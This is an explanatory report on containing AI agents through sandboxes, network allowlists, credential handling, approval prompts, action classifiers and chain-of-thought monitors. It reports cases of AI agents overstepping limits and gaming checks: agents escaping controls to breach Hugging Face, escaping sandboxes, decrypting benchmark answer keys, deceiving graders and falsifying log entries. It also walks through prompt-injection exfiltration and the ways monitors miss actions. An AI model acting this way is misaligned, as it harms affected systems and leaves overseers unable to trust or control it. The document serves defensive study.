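# Reasonable containment for AI systems: sandboxes, guardrails and operating instructions, and when they fall short

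## What is containment, and what would make it reasonable?

Containment means the measures that limit what an AI system can reach or damage, whatever it tries to do. The term comes up mostly with agents, which are AI models that use software tools and can take many steps toward a task without a person directing each one. An agent that writes software can run commands, edit files and download code, so its errors can affect real machines. Developers therefore run agents on isolated computers, restrict their access to networks and passwords, check their actions automatically and give them written limits.

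Strictly, only the isolation and the access limits fit the definition, because written limits and automatic checks can fail depending on what the system does. In practice developers rely on all of these together, so anyone judging whether containment was reasonable has to consider them all. That question became practical in July 2026, when agents OpenAI was testing got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

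### Agents, and why developers test them with safeguards off

A language model by itself produces text. An agent also needs a harness, which is software that connects the model to its tools, runs the commands the model writes and feeds back the results so that the model can choose a next step. ASD's ACSC, the Australian government's cyber security centre, published guidance on agents in May 2026 with five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. They list the ability to accomplish underspecified objectives as one trait of agents. For example, a person can ask an agent to keep a server running as much as possible without saying how. The agencies warn that an agent with that goal might switch off security updates, because updates require reboots.

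Developers run agents long before customers do. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, and the training process strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. In evaluation, developers measure what the model can do. OpenAI describes a common setting for both, in which an isolated virtual computer in the cloud carries out the model's actions, with internet access turned off for some tasks.

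A finished product's safeguards interfere with evaluations of dangerous skills, such as breaking into software. If a filter blocks every attempted attack, the developer doesn't learn what the model could do without the filter, and so can't tell how strong the filter needs to be. OpenAI gives roughly this reason for running its cybersecurity evaluations with fewer safeguards than its products have. It left out the product system prompts (standing instructions to the model), the product harness, the automatic reviewers and the safety classifiers. ASD's ACSC and its partners likewise advise testers to draw out an agent's full range of behaviour, for instance by sampling many responses to one prompt and keeping the best.

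Not every safeguard spoils a measurement, though. A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning and alerts an engineer doesn't change the score, and neither does better isolation if the task doesn't need the network. The case for switching safeguards off therefore applies only to those that change the agent's behaviour. The other safeguards matter more once these are off. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) describes US agencies' October 2026 advice for agents on long tasks with little supervision, "especially pre-deployment models and those with reduced safeguards".

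### Four layers and one missing package

An agent's ordinary work might include fixing a program that fails its tests because it needs a package (a bundle of ready-made code) that nobody has installed. The package is on a public server.

A **sandbox** is an isolated computing environment in which the agent's code runs with restricted access to other systems. OpenAI's *Cloud environments* describes how this works for Codex, the company's coding agent. Codex creates a container (a walled-off portion of a computer) and copies the project into it. A setup script then runs with internet access and installs what the programmer listed. The agent starts only after that, with its own internet access off by default, so it can't download a package the script missed unless that setting is changed. In the version of Codex that runs on a programmer's own machine, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, package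 managers and other programs that the agent launches inherit the same boundaries, so the agent can't get around them by switching tools.

**Permission restrictions** are technical limits on which files, credentials, tools or network addresses an agent may use. A programmer who wants the agent to fetch packages itself can use the preset allowlist described in OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, which permits about seventy domains commonly used for packages and source code and refuses all others. The programmer can also restrict the agent to request types meant for reading, which blocks those meant for uploading. The allowlist is still broad, since it includes github.com, google.com and azure.com, where many people can publish material or run services.

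Containment also covers credentials. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, secrets configured for a cloud task are available during setup, and Codex removes them before the agent begins. Anthropic lets cloud sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code, use network secrets without seeing them. Both designs follow the principle of least privilege, which is to give an agent only the access its task requires.

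**Guardrails.** A guardrail is a check on behaviour, such as a classifier, a monitor or an approval step, that can block or flag an action. When the sandbox refuses the download, the agent can request an exception. By default a person decides whether to grant it. In OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a second AI agent decides instead and gives its reasons. If it refuses, the harness tells the main agent to find a materially safer path or to stop and ask the user. The reviewer sees only requests that need approval, not what the agent does inside the sandbox, so the more the sandbox allows, the less the reviewer checks.

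**Operating instructions.** The last layer is text that tells the model its task, its limits and what to do when it cannot proceed. For the missing package, it might tell the agent to make the tests pass, install only from the official package index, and stop and report if the package isn't there. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which gHale describes, says developers should state which systems and actions the task authorises, along with any restrictions. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend explicit "do-not-do" rules.

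### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

These layers work in two ways, and most disputes about containment are about the difference. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering post from May 2026, separates controls on the agent's environment, which set a hard boundary on what it can reach, from measures such as system prompts, classifiers and training. According to the post, these other measures shape only what an agent "tends to do", because models are probabilistic. A practical way to classify a measure is to suppose that the agent attempts a forbidden action with all its skill, and ask what would stop it. A download fails if the network is off, but nothing stops it if the only safeguard is an instruction not to download.

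In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher sent an employee an ordinary-looking request to run a prompt in Claude Code. Among its routine setup steps, the prompt told the agent to read the employee's cloud credentials, encode them and send them to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. The model-level defences relied on what the user wanted, and they had nothing unusual to detect because the user had supplied the instruction. Blocking outgoing traffic to unapproved addresses would have stopped the transfer every time, regardless of how the model interpreted the request.

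Guardrails are harder to classify. A fixed rule that refuses one particular command works much like a permission restriction, but a classifier judges each action and is sometimes wrong. The one Anthropic built to approve actions in Claude Code lets through about 17% of what the company calls overeager actions, and Anthropic describes it in its documentation as "a per-action control, not an isolation boundary". Human approval has the same weakness, since users of Claude Code approved roughly 93% of the permission prompts they saw. It seems right to count classifiers, monitors and approvals with the influencing layers, even though they can physically block an action, because whether they block it depends on a judgement that a persuasive or unusual request can distort.

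The limiting layers, too, are effective only if the software enforcing them works and covers everything the agent uses. GitHub, which hosts software projects and offers its own coding agent, puts a firewall around that agent with a default allowlist of package sources. It warns that the firewall covers only processes the agent starts through its command-line tool, that sophisticated attacks may get past it, and that customers should not treat it as a comprehensive solution. NIST, NSA and CISA go further and advise developers to build controls on the expectation that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". The strength of a sandbox therefore depends partly on the model inside it, because an undiscovered flaw that is harmless with a weak model can give a way out to a model able to find it.

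### Where the danger comes from

Anthropic sorts the risks into three groups, and the missing package can illustrate each.

- **Misuse by a user** covers malice and carelessness alike. A programmer who finds the network block tiresome tells the agent to turn it off.
- **Misbehaviour by the model** is harmful action that nobody asked for. The agent, refused the download, works out another route to the package. Anthropic has seen its own models escape a sandbox to finish a task, search a project's version history for the answers to a coding test, and recognise a benchmark in order to decrypt its answer key.
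- **Attack from outside** reaches the agent through tools, files or the network. A common form is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent will read. OpenAI's example is a bug report containing a command that supposedly reproduces the bug. An agent that runs the command sends the project's latest commit message, a programmer's note on a change, to a stranger's server.

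Better models may not make any of this safer. Anthropic reports that more capable models make fewer mistakes but also find more surprising routes to a goal, often ones that get past "restrictions nobody thought to write down".

Whether an action counts as a "control incident" depends on its cause. NIST, NSA and CISA reserve the term for significant uninstructed actions, those that neither the operator nor an attacker directed. If an agent leaks data because of a planted instruction, they treat the action as instructed, so it falls outside the definition. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* interprets the test as whether the agent itself departed from its mandate. But a network block stops the same upload whether the idea came from a careless user, the model or an attacker, which is the main argument for building environmental limits first and adding the influencing layers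 on top.

### Blast radius and defence in depth

An agent's blast radius is the most damage it could do with the access it has. Anthropic divides the risk of a deployment into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could cause. By its account, training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the potential damage grows as agents gain abilities and access. By May 2026, the company routinely gave agents enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have rejected outright a year earlier.

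For the package-fixing agent, the blast radius depends mostly on where it runs. Inside a container with one copy of one project and no network, the worst outcome is a ruined copy. On a programmer's laptop, the agent may also reach cloud passwords, other projects and the company network. Shared services, such as an internal package server used by many sandboxes, are within the blast radius of every agent that can reach them. Shrinking the radius also limits what the agent can do. Anthropic concedes that its most tightly confined product, a temporary container on its own servers, is also the one in which the agent can do the least for the user.

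Defence in depth means using several layers of protection, so that one failure does not by itself cause harm. OpenAI (2026) describes the layers around the coding agents its staff use. Administrators require the sandbox, and users cannot override this. The network policy allows expected destinations, blocks named ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Agents' login credentials are kept in the operating system's protected store. Separate rules determine which commands may run outside the sandbox without approval, and logs let the security team reconstruct what an agent did and what the user had asked for.

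Adding a layer of containment helps only to the extent that it fails for different reasons than the existing layers. In Anthropic's credential exercise, the model's training and any classifier meant to detect departures from the user's wishes had the same weakness, and a single convincing prompt got past both. Controlling egress, the traffic leaving the sandbox, would have added far more protection than another classifier built on the same assumption, because it doesn't depend on judging anyone's intentions.

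### Three senses of "reasonable"

People who call a developer's containment reasonable, or unreasonable, can mean quite different things by it.

In engineering terms, containment is reasonable if it fits the threat. Whether it does depends on how capable the model is, what it could reach if a layer failed, and who is watching. Anthropic's rule of thumb is to match the strength of isolation to how well the user can oversee the model. A programmer who can read shell commands can catch some errors that an office worker can't. In an unattended evaluation, nobody is reading the commands, so the isolation has to be stronger.

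"Reasonable" can also mean consistent with a developer's own commitments. Laboratories publish policies stating which safeguards they will apply at each level of capability, and outsiders hold them to those policies. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that AI safety experts saw the Hugging Face break-in as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity. Applying this standard means comparing what the company did with its written promise, which may be stricter or looser than good engineering requires.

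In negligence law, reasonable care means taking the precautions that a prudent person would take in the same circumstances. Neither the developer's policy nor an engineer's opinion is enough by itself to settle whether containment meets that standard. The federal practices of October 2026 are voluntary, so departing from them is not automatically a legal wrong, but that doesn't determine how much weight a court would give them.

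The same sandbox can meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose the package-fixing agent runs in a container whose only outside connection is an internal package server, and the developer tested the container and found no flaw. An engineer would probably accept this for a weak model. If the model can discover unknown flaws, the engineer would want to know what the agent could reach after taking over the server, and might reject the design depending on the answer. If the company has promised to monitor every run of a model that strong, an unmonitored run breaks the promise even when nothing goes wrong. A negligence claim would normally arise only after someone was harmed, and the court would ask what a prudent developer could have foreseen and done at the time. The court might excuse a flaw that nobody could have expected, but it might also find against a company that had promised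 very little and kept all its promises.

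## How does a sandbox confine an agent, and how is its strength graded?

Whether a sandbox fits the threat depends first on what the agent still shares with the host, the machine running the sandbox. The most important shared part is usually the kernel, the core of the operating system. To open a file or a network connection, a program must send the kernel a request called a system call. Anyone who takes over the kernel controls everything running on it. The main isolation techniques differ in which kernel receives the agent's system calls.

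### From a restricted process to an unplugged machine

In a process sandbox, the agent's commands run as ordinary programs on the host, and the host's kernel blocks some of their requests. Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux are common tools for this. The restrictions have to cover more than files. A tutorial from Docker, a company that makes container software, shows that a process confined to one directory with an old Unix tool can still see all the other programs on the host and try to kill them. A process sandbox starts quickly and lets the agent use whatever is already on the computer, but the agent shares the host's kernel and can often read many of the host's files.

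A container gives programs their own view of files, processes and the network. It starts fast and runs most Linux software, but it uses the host's kernel. METR's *Isolation Levels*, the documentation for the research organisation's AI testing platform, notes that sandboxes share machines. A flaw in one machine's kernel could therefore expose every ordinary container on it.

A hardened container puts a layer between the agent and the host's kernel. With gVisor, the best-known example, the agent's system calls go to a second kernel that imitates the host's and runs as an ordinary program on it. An attack written for the host's kernel then reaches gVisor's kernel instead. The agent can still reach some of the host's kernel, but much less of it. This setup slows programs that make many system calls, and some things stop working. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026) warns that gVisor doesn't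 support containers running inside other containers, which some software projects need for their tests. On METR's platform, no hardened option can use a graphics processor, so a task that needs one has to run in an ordinary container.

A virtual machine has its own kernel, and software called a hypervisor divides the physical hardware between the virtual machine and the host. An agent that takes over this kernel controls only its own virtual machine, and would need another flaw, in the hypervisor or the hardware, to reach the host. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes a product that gives each coding agent a microVM, a stripped-down virtual machine that starts faster than a full one. The main drawback is less flexibility. In one of METR's microVM options, a task can't exceed its allotted memory or processor time even briefly, older 32-bit programs don't run, and a web browser fails unless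 someone turns off the browser's own sandbox.

A physically disconnected machine has no network connection to any other machine. *Isolate Endpoints from Network*, advice on handling compromised computers from the US cyber security agency CISA, lists physical disconnection as an option and warns that isolating critical machines may disrupt important operations. The drawbacks are greater for agents. Most leading models run on their developers' servers, so an agent on a disconnected machine needs a model that can run locally, and someone has to bring in every software package by hand. Disconnection also protects only the other machines, so an agent running without a sandbox can still destroy everything on the disconnected machine's disk.

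### Three products, three designs

Anthropic uses three of these techniques. Its chat product, claude.ai, runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, and the files last for one session. No code runs on the user's computer, so the container protects Anthropic's own systems and other customers. Claude Code, which works on a programmer's machine, uses a process sandbox. The agent can read files outside the project but write only inside it, and the network is off by default. The sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, because the agent no longer had to ask before acting within these limits.

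The third product, Claude Cowork, is for office workers, many of whom can't judge whether a shell command is safe. Anthropic ran it in a full virtual machine that could access only the folder the user had chosen and a settings folder. At first the harness ran inside the virtual machine too, so no outside process could exempt a command from confinement. Claude Code does have such a process, which decides for each command whether to enforce the sandbox, and a persuasive planted instruction or a careless click can lead to an exemption.

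Anthropic abandoned that design because the whole product froze if the virtual machine failed to start. It moved the harness out and now runs only the agent's code inside. It considers the loss of security minimal because the virtual machine still limits the files and network that this code can reach. Anthropic also moved out the local tool servers, small programs that connect the agent to other software. Docker likewise runs such servers on the host and tells users to treat them as trusted. So when an agent is said to run in a virtual machine, that may be true only of the code it executes. The agent may also be able to call tool servers on the host, which can do whatever the host allows.

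Keeping the harness outside the sandbox is also standard in testing. Inspect, an evaluation framework built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), runs outside the sandbox and sends commands in. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (August 2025) gives security as one reason, since nothing happens inside unless Inspect starts it. AISI adds that an agent might one day attack Inspect from within the sandbox. The harness therefore has to treat results from the sandbox as untrusted input.

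### Files, credentials and what survives the session

Most useful sandboxes have deliberate openings, and a strong kernel boundary doesn't stop an agent from using them. Shared folders are the most common. Cowork can mount a folder as read-only, as readable and writable, or as writable without permission to delete. Symbolic links, which are files that point to other locations, are easy to handle incorrectly. If the software checks a path before following the link, a link inside the permitted folder can lead outside it.

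Credentials need their own boundary, because an agent can come across them without looking for them. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup*, the security notes of an open-source project, describes three ways this happens. An agent asked to set up a login reads the password file to save the user a step. Someone plants an instruction requesting the contents of a credentials file. Or the agent inherits the secrets stored in the settings of the session that started it.

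The cleanest way to protect a secret is to keep it outside the sandbox. Docker's product has a credential proxy, an intermediary between the sandbox and the services it uses. Such a proxy can attach the real key to a request after it leaves the sandbox. The University of Cambridge tells its staff that when they sign in to Claude from a Docker sandbox, the login token stays on the host. Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the host's protected store and gives the virtual machine a token with narrower rights, which Anthropic can revoke separately. An agent can't leak a key it never sees, but it can still misuse the service, because the proxy will attach the key to harmful requests as well as harmless ones.

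A single-use machine is deleted after each task, along with any program the agent left running and any change it made to the system. Deletion doesn't remove what the agent wrote to a shared folder, such as a script that runs the next time the programmer saves a change. Anthropic worries about the same problem with memory files and project instructions, which an agent reloads at every start. If an attacker gets an instruction into one of those, the agent will read it again even on a new machine.

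### What an allowlist entry grants

Network rules vary in how hard they are to evade. The weakest is a setting that tells programs to send their traffic through a filtering proxy, which any program can ignore by connecting directly. A stronger rule redirects all traffic, including direct connections, and the strongest gives the sandbox no network device. At METR's "strict" level, a sandbox starts with no internet access. The person running the test can then allow full access or list particular sites. Each site must be listed by its exact name, because METR doesn't accept patterns that match multiple addresses.

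A sandbox rule that no program can evade may still allow an attack. An outside party reported such a case to Anthropic. Cowork's allowlist included api.anthropic.com, the address of Anthropic's own service, because the product can't work without it. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an API key (a password for programs) for the attacker's account. Following the instructions, Claude read other files in the folder and used the key to upload them to Anthropic's file service. The proxy allowed the upload because the address was on the list. It didn't check whose account the key belonged to or whether the product had any reason to upload files there. The user's files ended up in the attacker's account even though nothing had broken out of the sandbox.

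Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, that forwards a request only if it carries the session token issued to that machine. The proxy also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. It has to be inside the virtual machine because a request from Cowork looks the same to the servers as one from any other customer. That location probably makes it easier to attack than a control on the host, since an agent that took over the virtual machine's kernel could try to switch it off.

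Anthropic concluded that an allowlist is better understood as granting capabilities than as filtering destinations. Adding an address gives the agent every function available there, including ones the developer never thought about. For the package-fixing agent, that includes publishing on any code-hosting site in its allowlist. Even an agent limited to requests meant for reading can send out stolen data by writing it into the address it requests.

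The connection to the model can also bypass a sandbox's network rules. Some model providers offer web search or code execution on their own servers, where those rules have no effect. METR tells its users to treat turning on such a tool as granting network access. CoSAI likewise recommends treating every permitted channel, including the one to the model, as a possible way out.

An agent can still learn about the world outside its sandbox when the network is closed. In a test of OpenClaw, an AI agent, AISI blocked all outside access except internal proxies to language models and told the agent to find out what it could about its surroundings. The agent identified AISI by name, inferred the operator's full name, and worked out part of the institute's cloud infrastructure and a timeline of its research. Some of the clues were domain names in network settings and security certificates, which nobody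 had thought of as secrets.

### Home-built parts and lost visibility

In Anthropic's experience, the failures were in parts it had built itself. Its allowlist proxy let the files out, while the hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp (a Linux filter on system calls) held up in all three products. Claude Code had a similar weakness. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received several vulnerability reports, three of which involved code that ran before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a programmer downloaded a project containing a settings file written by an attacker. Claude Code read the file at startup and ran a command from it before asking whether the programmer trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading project settings.

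The pattern is plausible, because attackers have spent years on hypervisors and hardly any time on a new proxy. But the evidence is one company's account of the failures it knows about, up to May 2026. That evidence supports using mature software for the main boundary, but doesn't show that it will hold against later models. It also doesn't show that a developer can avoid home-built parts, since somebody has to write the rules that connect a standard sandbox to a particular product.

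Anthropic's business customers noticed another drawback of strong isolation, which is that the boundary confining the agent also blocks their security software. Companies install endpoint detection software on employees' computers to watch for suspicious activity. From the host, this software can detect Cowork only as a single closed process and can't inspect what happens inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this isn't live monitoring.

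A developer can get some of the visibility back by recording events at the boundary. CoSAI recommends alerts for blocked network requests, refused system calls and any attempt to change the sandbox's settings, with the records kept where the agent can't edit them. Recording can make programs slower to start. One of METR's microVM configurations makes every program wait until the system has recorded its start. In METR's measurements on half a processor, a loop that started one program after another managed about 35 starts a second in this configuration, against about 410 in one without the wait. Both use the same kind of virtual machine, so the slowdown comes from the recording. The slowdown disappeared when 64 such loops ran at once.

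### Grading the boundaries

A sandbox has many separate boundaries, so calling an agent "sandboxed" gives little information about how well it is confined. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, an open project that scores 26 products, divides a sandbox into seven layers and grades the strength of each from 0 to 4. The layers are compute isolation, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over actions, and records of what the agent did.

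- 0 means that nothing enforces the boundary.
- 1 means that the agent's programs can ignore or undo it.
- 2 means that separate software enforces it, though the operator can still change the settings.
- 3 means that the kernel enforces it and nobody can loosen it during the session.
- 4 means that the hardware enforces it, or that the thing at risk doesn't exist inside the sandbox.

A second score, from 0 to 3, measures how finely each control distinguishes between cases. The project's scoring guide, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, lists typical strength scores. For compute isolation, a plain container gets 2, gVisor gets 3 and a microVM gets 4. A process sandbox that uses kernel filters also gets 3, so a container isn't automatically stronger. An agent running without a sandbox on a computer that has no network device would get 0 for compute isolation and 4 for the network.

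Suppose a small company builds a sandbox for the package-fixing agent. It buys a good virtual machine, then copies in a cloud password so the agent can run all the tests. Under the guide's rules, the result would look like this.

| Layer | What the company built | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Compute isolation | A microVM with its own kernel | 4 |
| Resource limits | Fixed memory and processor time | 4 |
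| Files | A separate disk with a copy of the project | 4 |
| Network | A setting that asks programs to use a filtering proxy | 1 |
| Credentials | An unprotected cloud password | 0 |
| Control over actions | A list of forbidden commands | 1 |
| Records | A log of every command | 2 |

Although the average is a respectable-sounding 2.3 or so, an agent can send the password out by reading it, ignoring the proxy setting and connecting directly. Removing the password would prevent this, but a better virtual machine wouldn't, because the agent doesn't need to escape. The taxonomy's announcement describes much the same combination (a strong virtual machine, an open network and raw credentials) as the most common setup and a false sense of security.

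The guide names seven threats and sets a minimum score for each layer that matters to a threat, rather than averaging the scores. For example, data theft counts as addressed only if files, network and credentials each score at least 2. By these rules, the company's sandbox fully addresses two threats, escape and exhaustion of the host's resources. A sandbox that scores 2 in every layer has a lower average but fully addresses six.

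These rules have gaps too. The guide rates protection against data theft as "partial" when any one of the three layers reaches 2, so the company's sandbox earns that rating for its separate disk, even though the agent can send the password out in a single request. Cowork shows a more serious gap. Before the fix, it kept the user's credentials outside the sandbox, showed the agent only chosen folders and sent traffic through a proxy. It would probably have passed all three minimums, yet an attack still got files out. The minimums count only strength, which measures how hard a rule is to get around, and this attack complied with the rule. They leave out the score for how fine the control is, which the fix would have improved.

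The taxonomy recommends filling gaps by combining products and taking the higher score at each layer, but the products may not work together. METR reports that bubblewrap fails inside one of its microVM options, so a developer who combines those two would get a high score even though bubblewrap doesn't work.

The published scores also rest on thin evidence. *The AI escape is a red herring*, a TechRadar opinion piece by the chief executive of the software vendor Coder, dates the taxonomy to March 2026 and says its scorers inferred nearly every entry from documentation. The guide calls such scores preliminary, and the project supplies a program that tests a sandbox from the inside. Measurements from the inside can also mislead. METR warns that gVisor can look less isolated than an ordinary container because some dangerous-looking controls appear open but are imitations that have no effect on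 the host. The TechRadar piece adds that the taxonomy has no layer for what happens after containment fails, such as an automatic shutdown, and that a sandbox can score well for its records even if an alert takes days to reach a person.

The protocol in AISI's toolkit classifies isolation along three axes and doesn't produce a score. The axes are tooling (which tools the model has and whether it can run code), host (how hard it is to escape or compromise the machine) and network (which outside systems the model can reach). A test that only asks a model questions can rely on tooling isolation, since a model with no tools has no means of escape. A test of hacking skill needs code execution, so host and network isolation have to be stronger. AISI supplies a simple container setup, a version for larger and more complex environments, and one based on virtual machines for high-risk tests. The senior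 person responsible for the evaluation and the technical lead choose between them case by case. This approach is harder to compare across organisations than numerical scores, but it makes people consider what a particular test needs.

Under any scheme, the grade describes the sandbox's design, and a single wrong setting can make the running sandbox weaker than that design. CoSAI recommends automatically checking before every run that the network is closed and the file limits are enforced. At METR's strict level, a test does not start if any of the level's controls is unavailable.

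### Reaching a resource and having authority over it

An agent can cause harm without leaving its permitted boundary. CoSAI cites a case, reported by ABC Australia in August 2026, in which a consumer agent running on Claude was booking a gym class and cancelled a stranger's reservation, which nobody had asked it to do. The gym's booking system didn't check who was cancelling. The agent had legitimate access to that system and needed it for the task, so no sandbox would have stopped the cancellation. A sandbox determines whether an agent can reach a resource, while authorisation determines what it may do there. In this case, the authorisation limits covered which function the agent could call but not whose reservation it could change.

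CoSAI recommends bounding an agent's authority. Permission for each action should depend on who is acting, what the action is, which resource it affects and under what conditions. A control outside the agent's reach should check every call. A booking agent's credential would then work only for its own user's reservations. If the agent passes part of the job to a second agent, that agent should get the same authority or less, and the action should fail if any system along the way can't express the limit.

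The gym should have checked as well, but the developer of an agent that visits thousands of websites can't count on all of them to do so. The developer also can't write precise limits for every site, which is probably why bounded authority is easier to apply inside a company, where the developer controls both the agent and the systems it uses. This is true of the package-fixing agent. Its network rule has to let it reach the company's package server, but if its credential can download packages and can't publish or delete them, the agent can't replace a package that other projects depend on.

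## What do guardrails catch, and what do they miss?

When nobody can write precise limits in advance, a person or another program has to judge the agent's actions one at a time. There are four common ways to do this. A person can approve each action, or a second model can review it before it runs. A classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) can screen the agent's inputs and outputs. A monitor can also read the agent's written reasoning. All four sometimes let bad actions through and sometimes stop harmless ones. Developers can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, so a catch rate means little without the corresponding false-alarm rate.

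### Human approval

Claude Code originally read files freely but asked the user before writing a file, running a command or using the network. A programmer could get dozens or hundreds of these requests a day. The 93% approval rate came from Anthropic's usage records, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%. Neither figure measures how many dangerous actions users approve, since most requests are harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents and only 3% of individual requests, which suggests that they read the plans but approve many individual requests without reading them carefully.

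This loss of attention is known as approval fatigue. To test it, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% once they had answered 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, Anthropic's automatic reviewer, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had no projects of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than people working on real systems, and Anthropic published the study to support a change to its product. These limitations do not as easily explain why testers refused less often later in a session.

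Users also turn off permission prompts. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff let the company's coding agent run any command beginning with "python", which allows it to do almost anything. An agent that asks for permission too often can therefore end up less supervised than one that rarely asks.

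That is the best argument for the operating-system sandbox Anthropic added to Claude Code. The sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. That figure doesn't measure how many dangerous actions people caught, though they may read the remaining prompts more carefully.

### Automatic review before an action runs

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how a classifier reviews an agent's actions. The agent can read files, and edit files inside the project, without review. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier, which makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is instructed to err toward blocking. If it decides to block, it reviews the action again and reasons in writing before making a final decision. A blocked agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user takes over.

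The second look cuts false alarms from 8.5% of ordinary actions to 0.4%, but it also raises the miss rate on overeager actions from 6.6% to 17%. In an overeager action, the agent goes beyond what the user authorised while trying to help. The claim that auto mode catches about 83% of these actions comes from the 17% miss rate. That rate was measured on only 52 real actions, so given sampling error alone, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. The classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts at data theft.

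In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a user asks the agent to clean up a proposed set of code changes, and the agent does so by overwriting the project's history, which the user never agreed to. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good.

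Miss rates were lower in newer tests, which used different material. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the attacks Apollo had shared and a set it had held back. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

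OpenAI's equivalent is Auto-review. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustration from internal use in which an agent takes 10,000 actions, and 720 of them need review because they reach outside the sandbox. The reviewer refuses seven, and the agent finds a safer route in four of those cases. Auto-review approves about 99% of requests, an even higher share than Claude Code's users do. A high approval rate therefore doesn't prove that a reviewer is inattentive, and a better test is whether the few refusals fall on the right actions.

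On artificial tests, Auto-review refused 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions prompted by planted instructions. The second figure covers three kinds of attack, and falls to 90.2% when the test also includes destructive deletions and data tampering, although the researchers often agreed with Auto-review that the cases it allowed weren't serious. They also found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands, and they warn that a model hiding its intent could do harm inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check actions.

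### Classifiers on inputs and outputs

An input classifier checks a web page, file or tool result for planted instructions before the agent reads it. In auto mode, it adds a warning to suspicious material and lets the agent decide what to do. Other classifiers check the user's request and the model's output, and can end the session if they find something forbidden, such as help with a cyberattack.

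Attackers can try more than once, so a single success rate is misleading. Anthropic reports that planted instructions succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time on one attempt, and 5 to 6% of the time after 100 attempts in which the attacker adapted to earlier failures. The figures come from a benchmark by Gray Swan, an AI security company, and measure the model's resistance to injection. The rise doesn't necessarily mean that the attackers learned much, because a one-in-a-thousand chance, repeated 100 times independently, gives almost a one-in-ten chance of at least one success.

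A newer test by Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three newer Claude models running auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. However, Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review. The test also provides little evidence of what auto mode contributes, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the newest Claude models without it. It used a fixed set of attacks, so the results don't show how well the models would resist an attacker who keeps adapting.

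### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a second model reads this reasoning, usually along with the actions, and looks for signs of unwanted behaviour such as deception or attempts to get round a safeguard. Live monitors can block an action or alert an engineer, but offline monitors read the records afterwards, so they can't prevent the actions they flag.

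An agent's reasoning can reveal things that a list of its commands doesn't. During the Hugging Face incident, one agent wrote that attacking the company was "arguably unauthorized" and then considered going ahead. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes its agents as highly explicit in their reasoning about trying to deceive the program that scored their work.

But models don't always write down everything that influences them, and the monitor also needs accurate records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that agents had falsified some entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated, all on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the falsification attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors read. Both can be true if the monitors use a separate record, so a developer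 should check that the agent can't alter the copy the monitor reads.

### What the monitors would have caught

After their agents broke into real systems during hacking tests, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their monitors on the records of those tests. OpenAI says that the chain-of-thought monitoring it had deployed by August 2026 would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI wasn't running such monitors on these tests at the time. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company didn't learn of the breach until a week later. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI also found that Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record it tested.

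Anthropic ran several checks against three incidents. It says the live blocking monitors it had recently built to detect sandbox escapes catch the behaviour reliably, but it gives no rate. The other checks had more mixed results.

| Check | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
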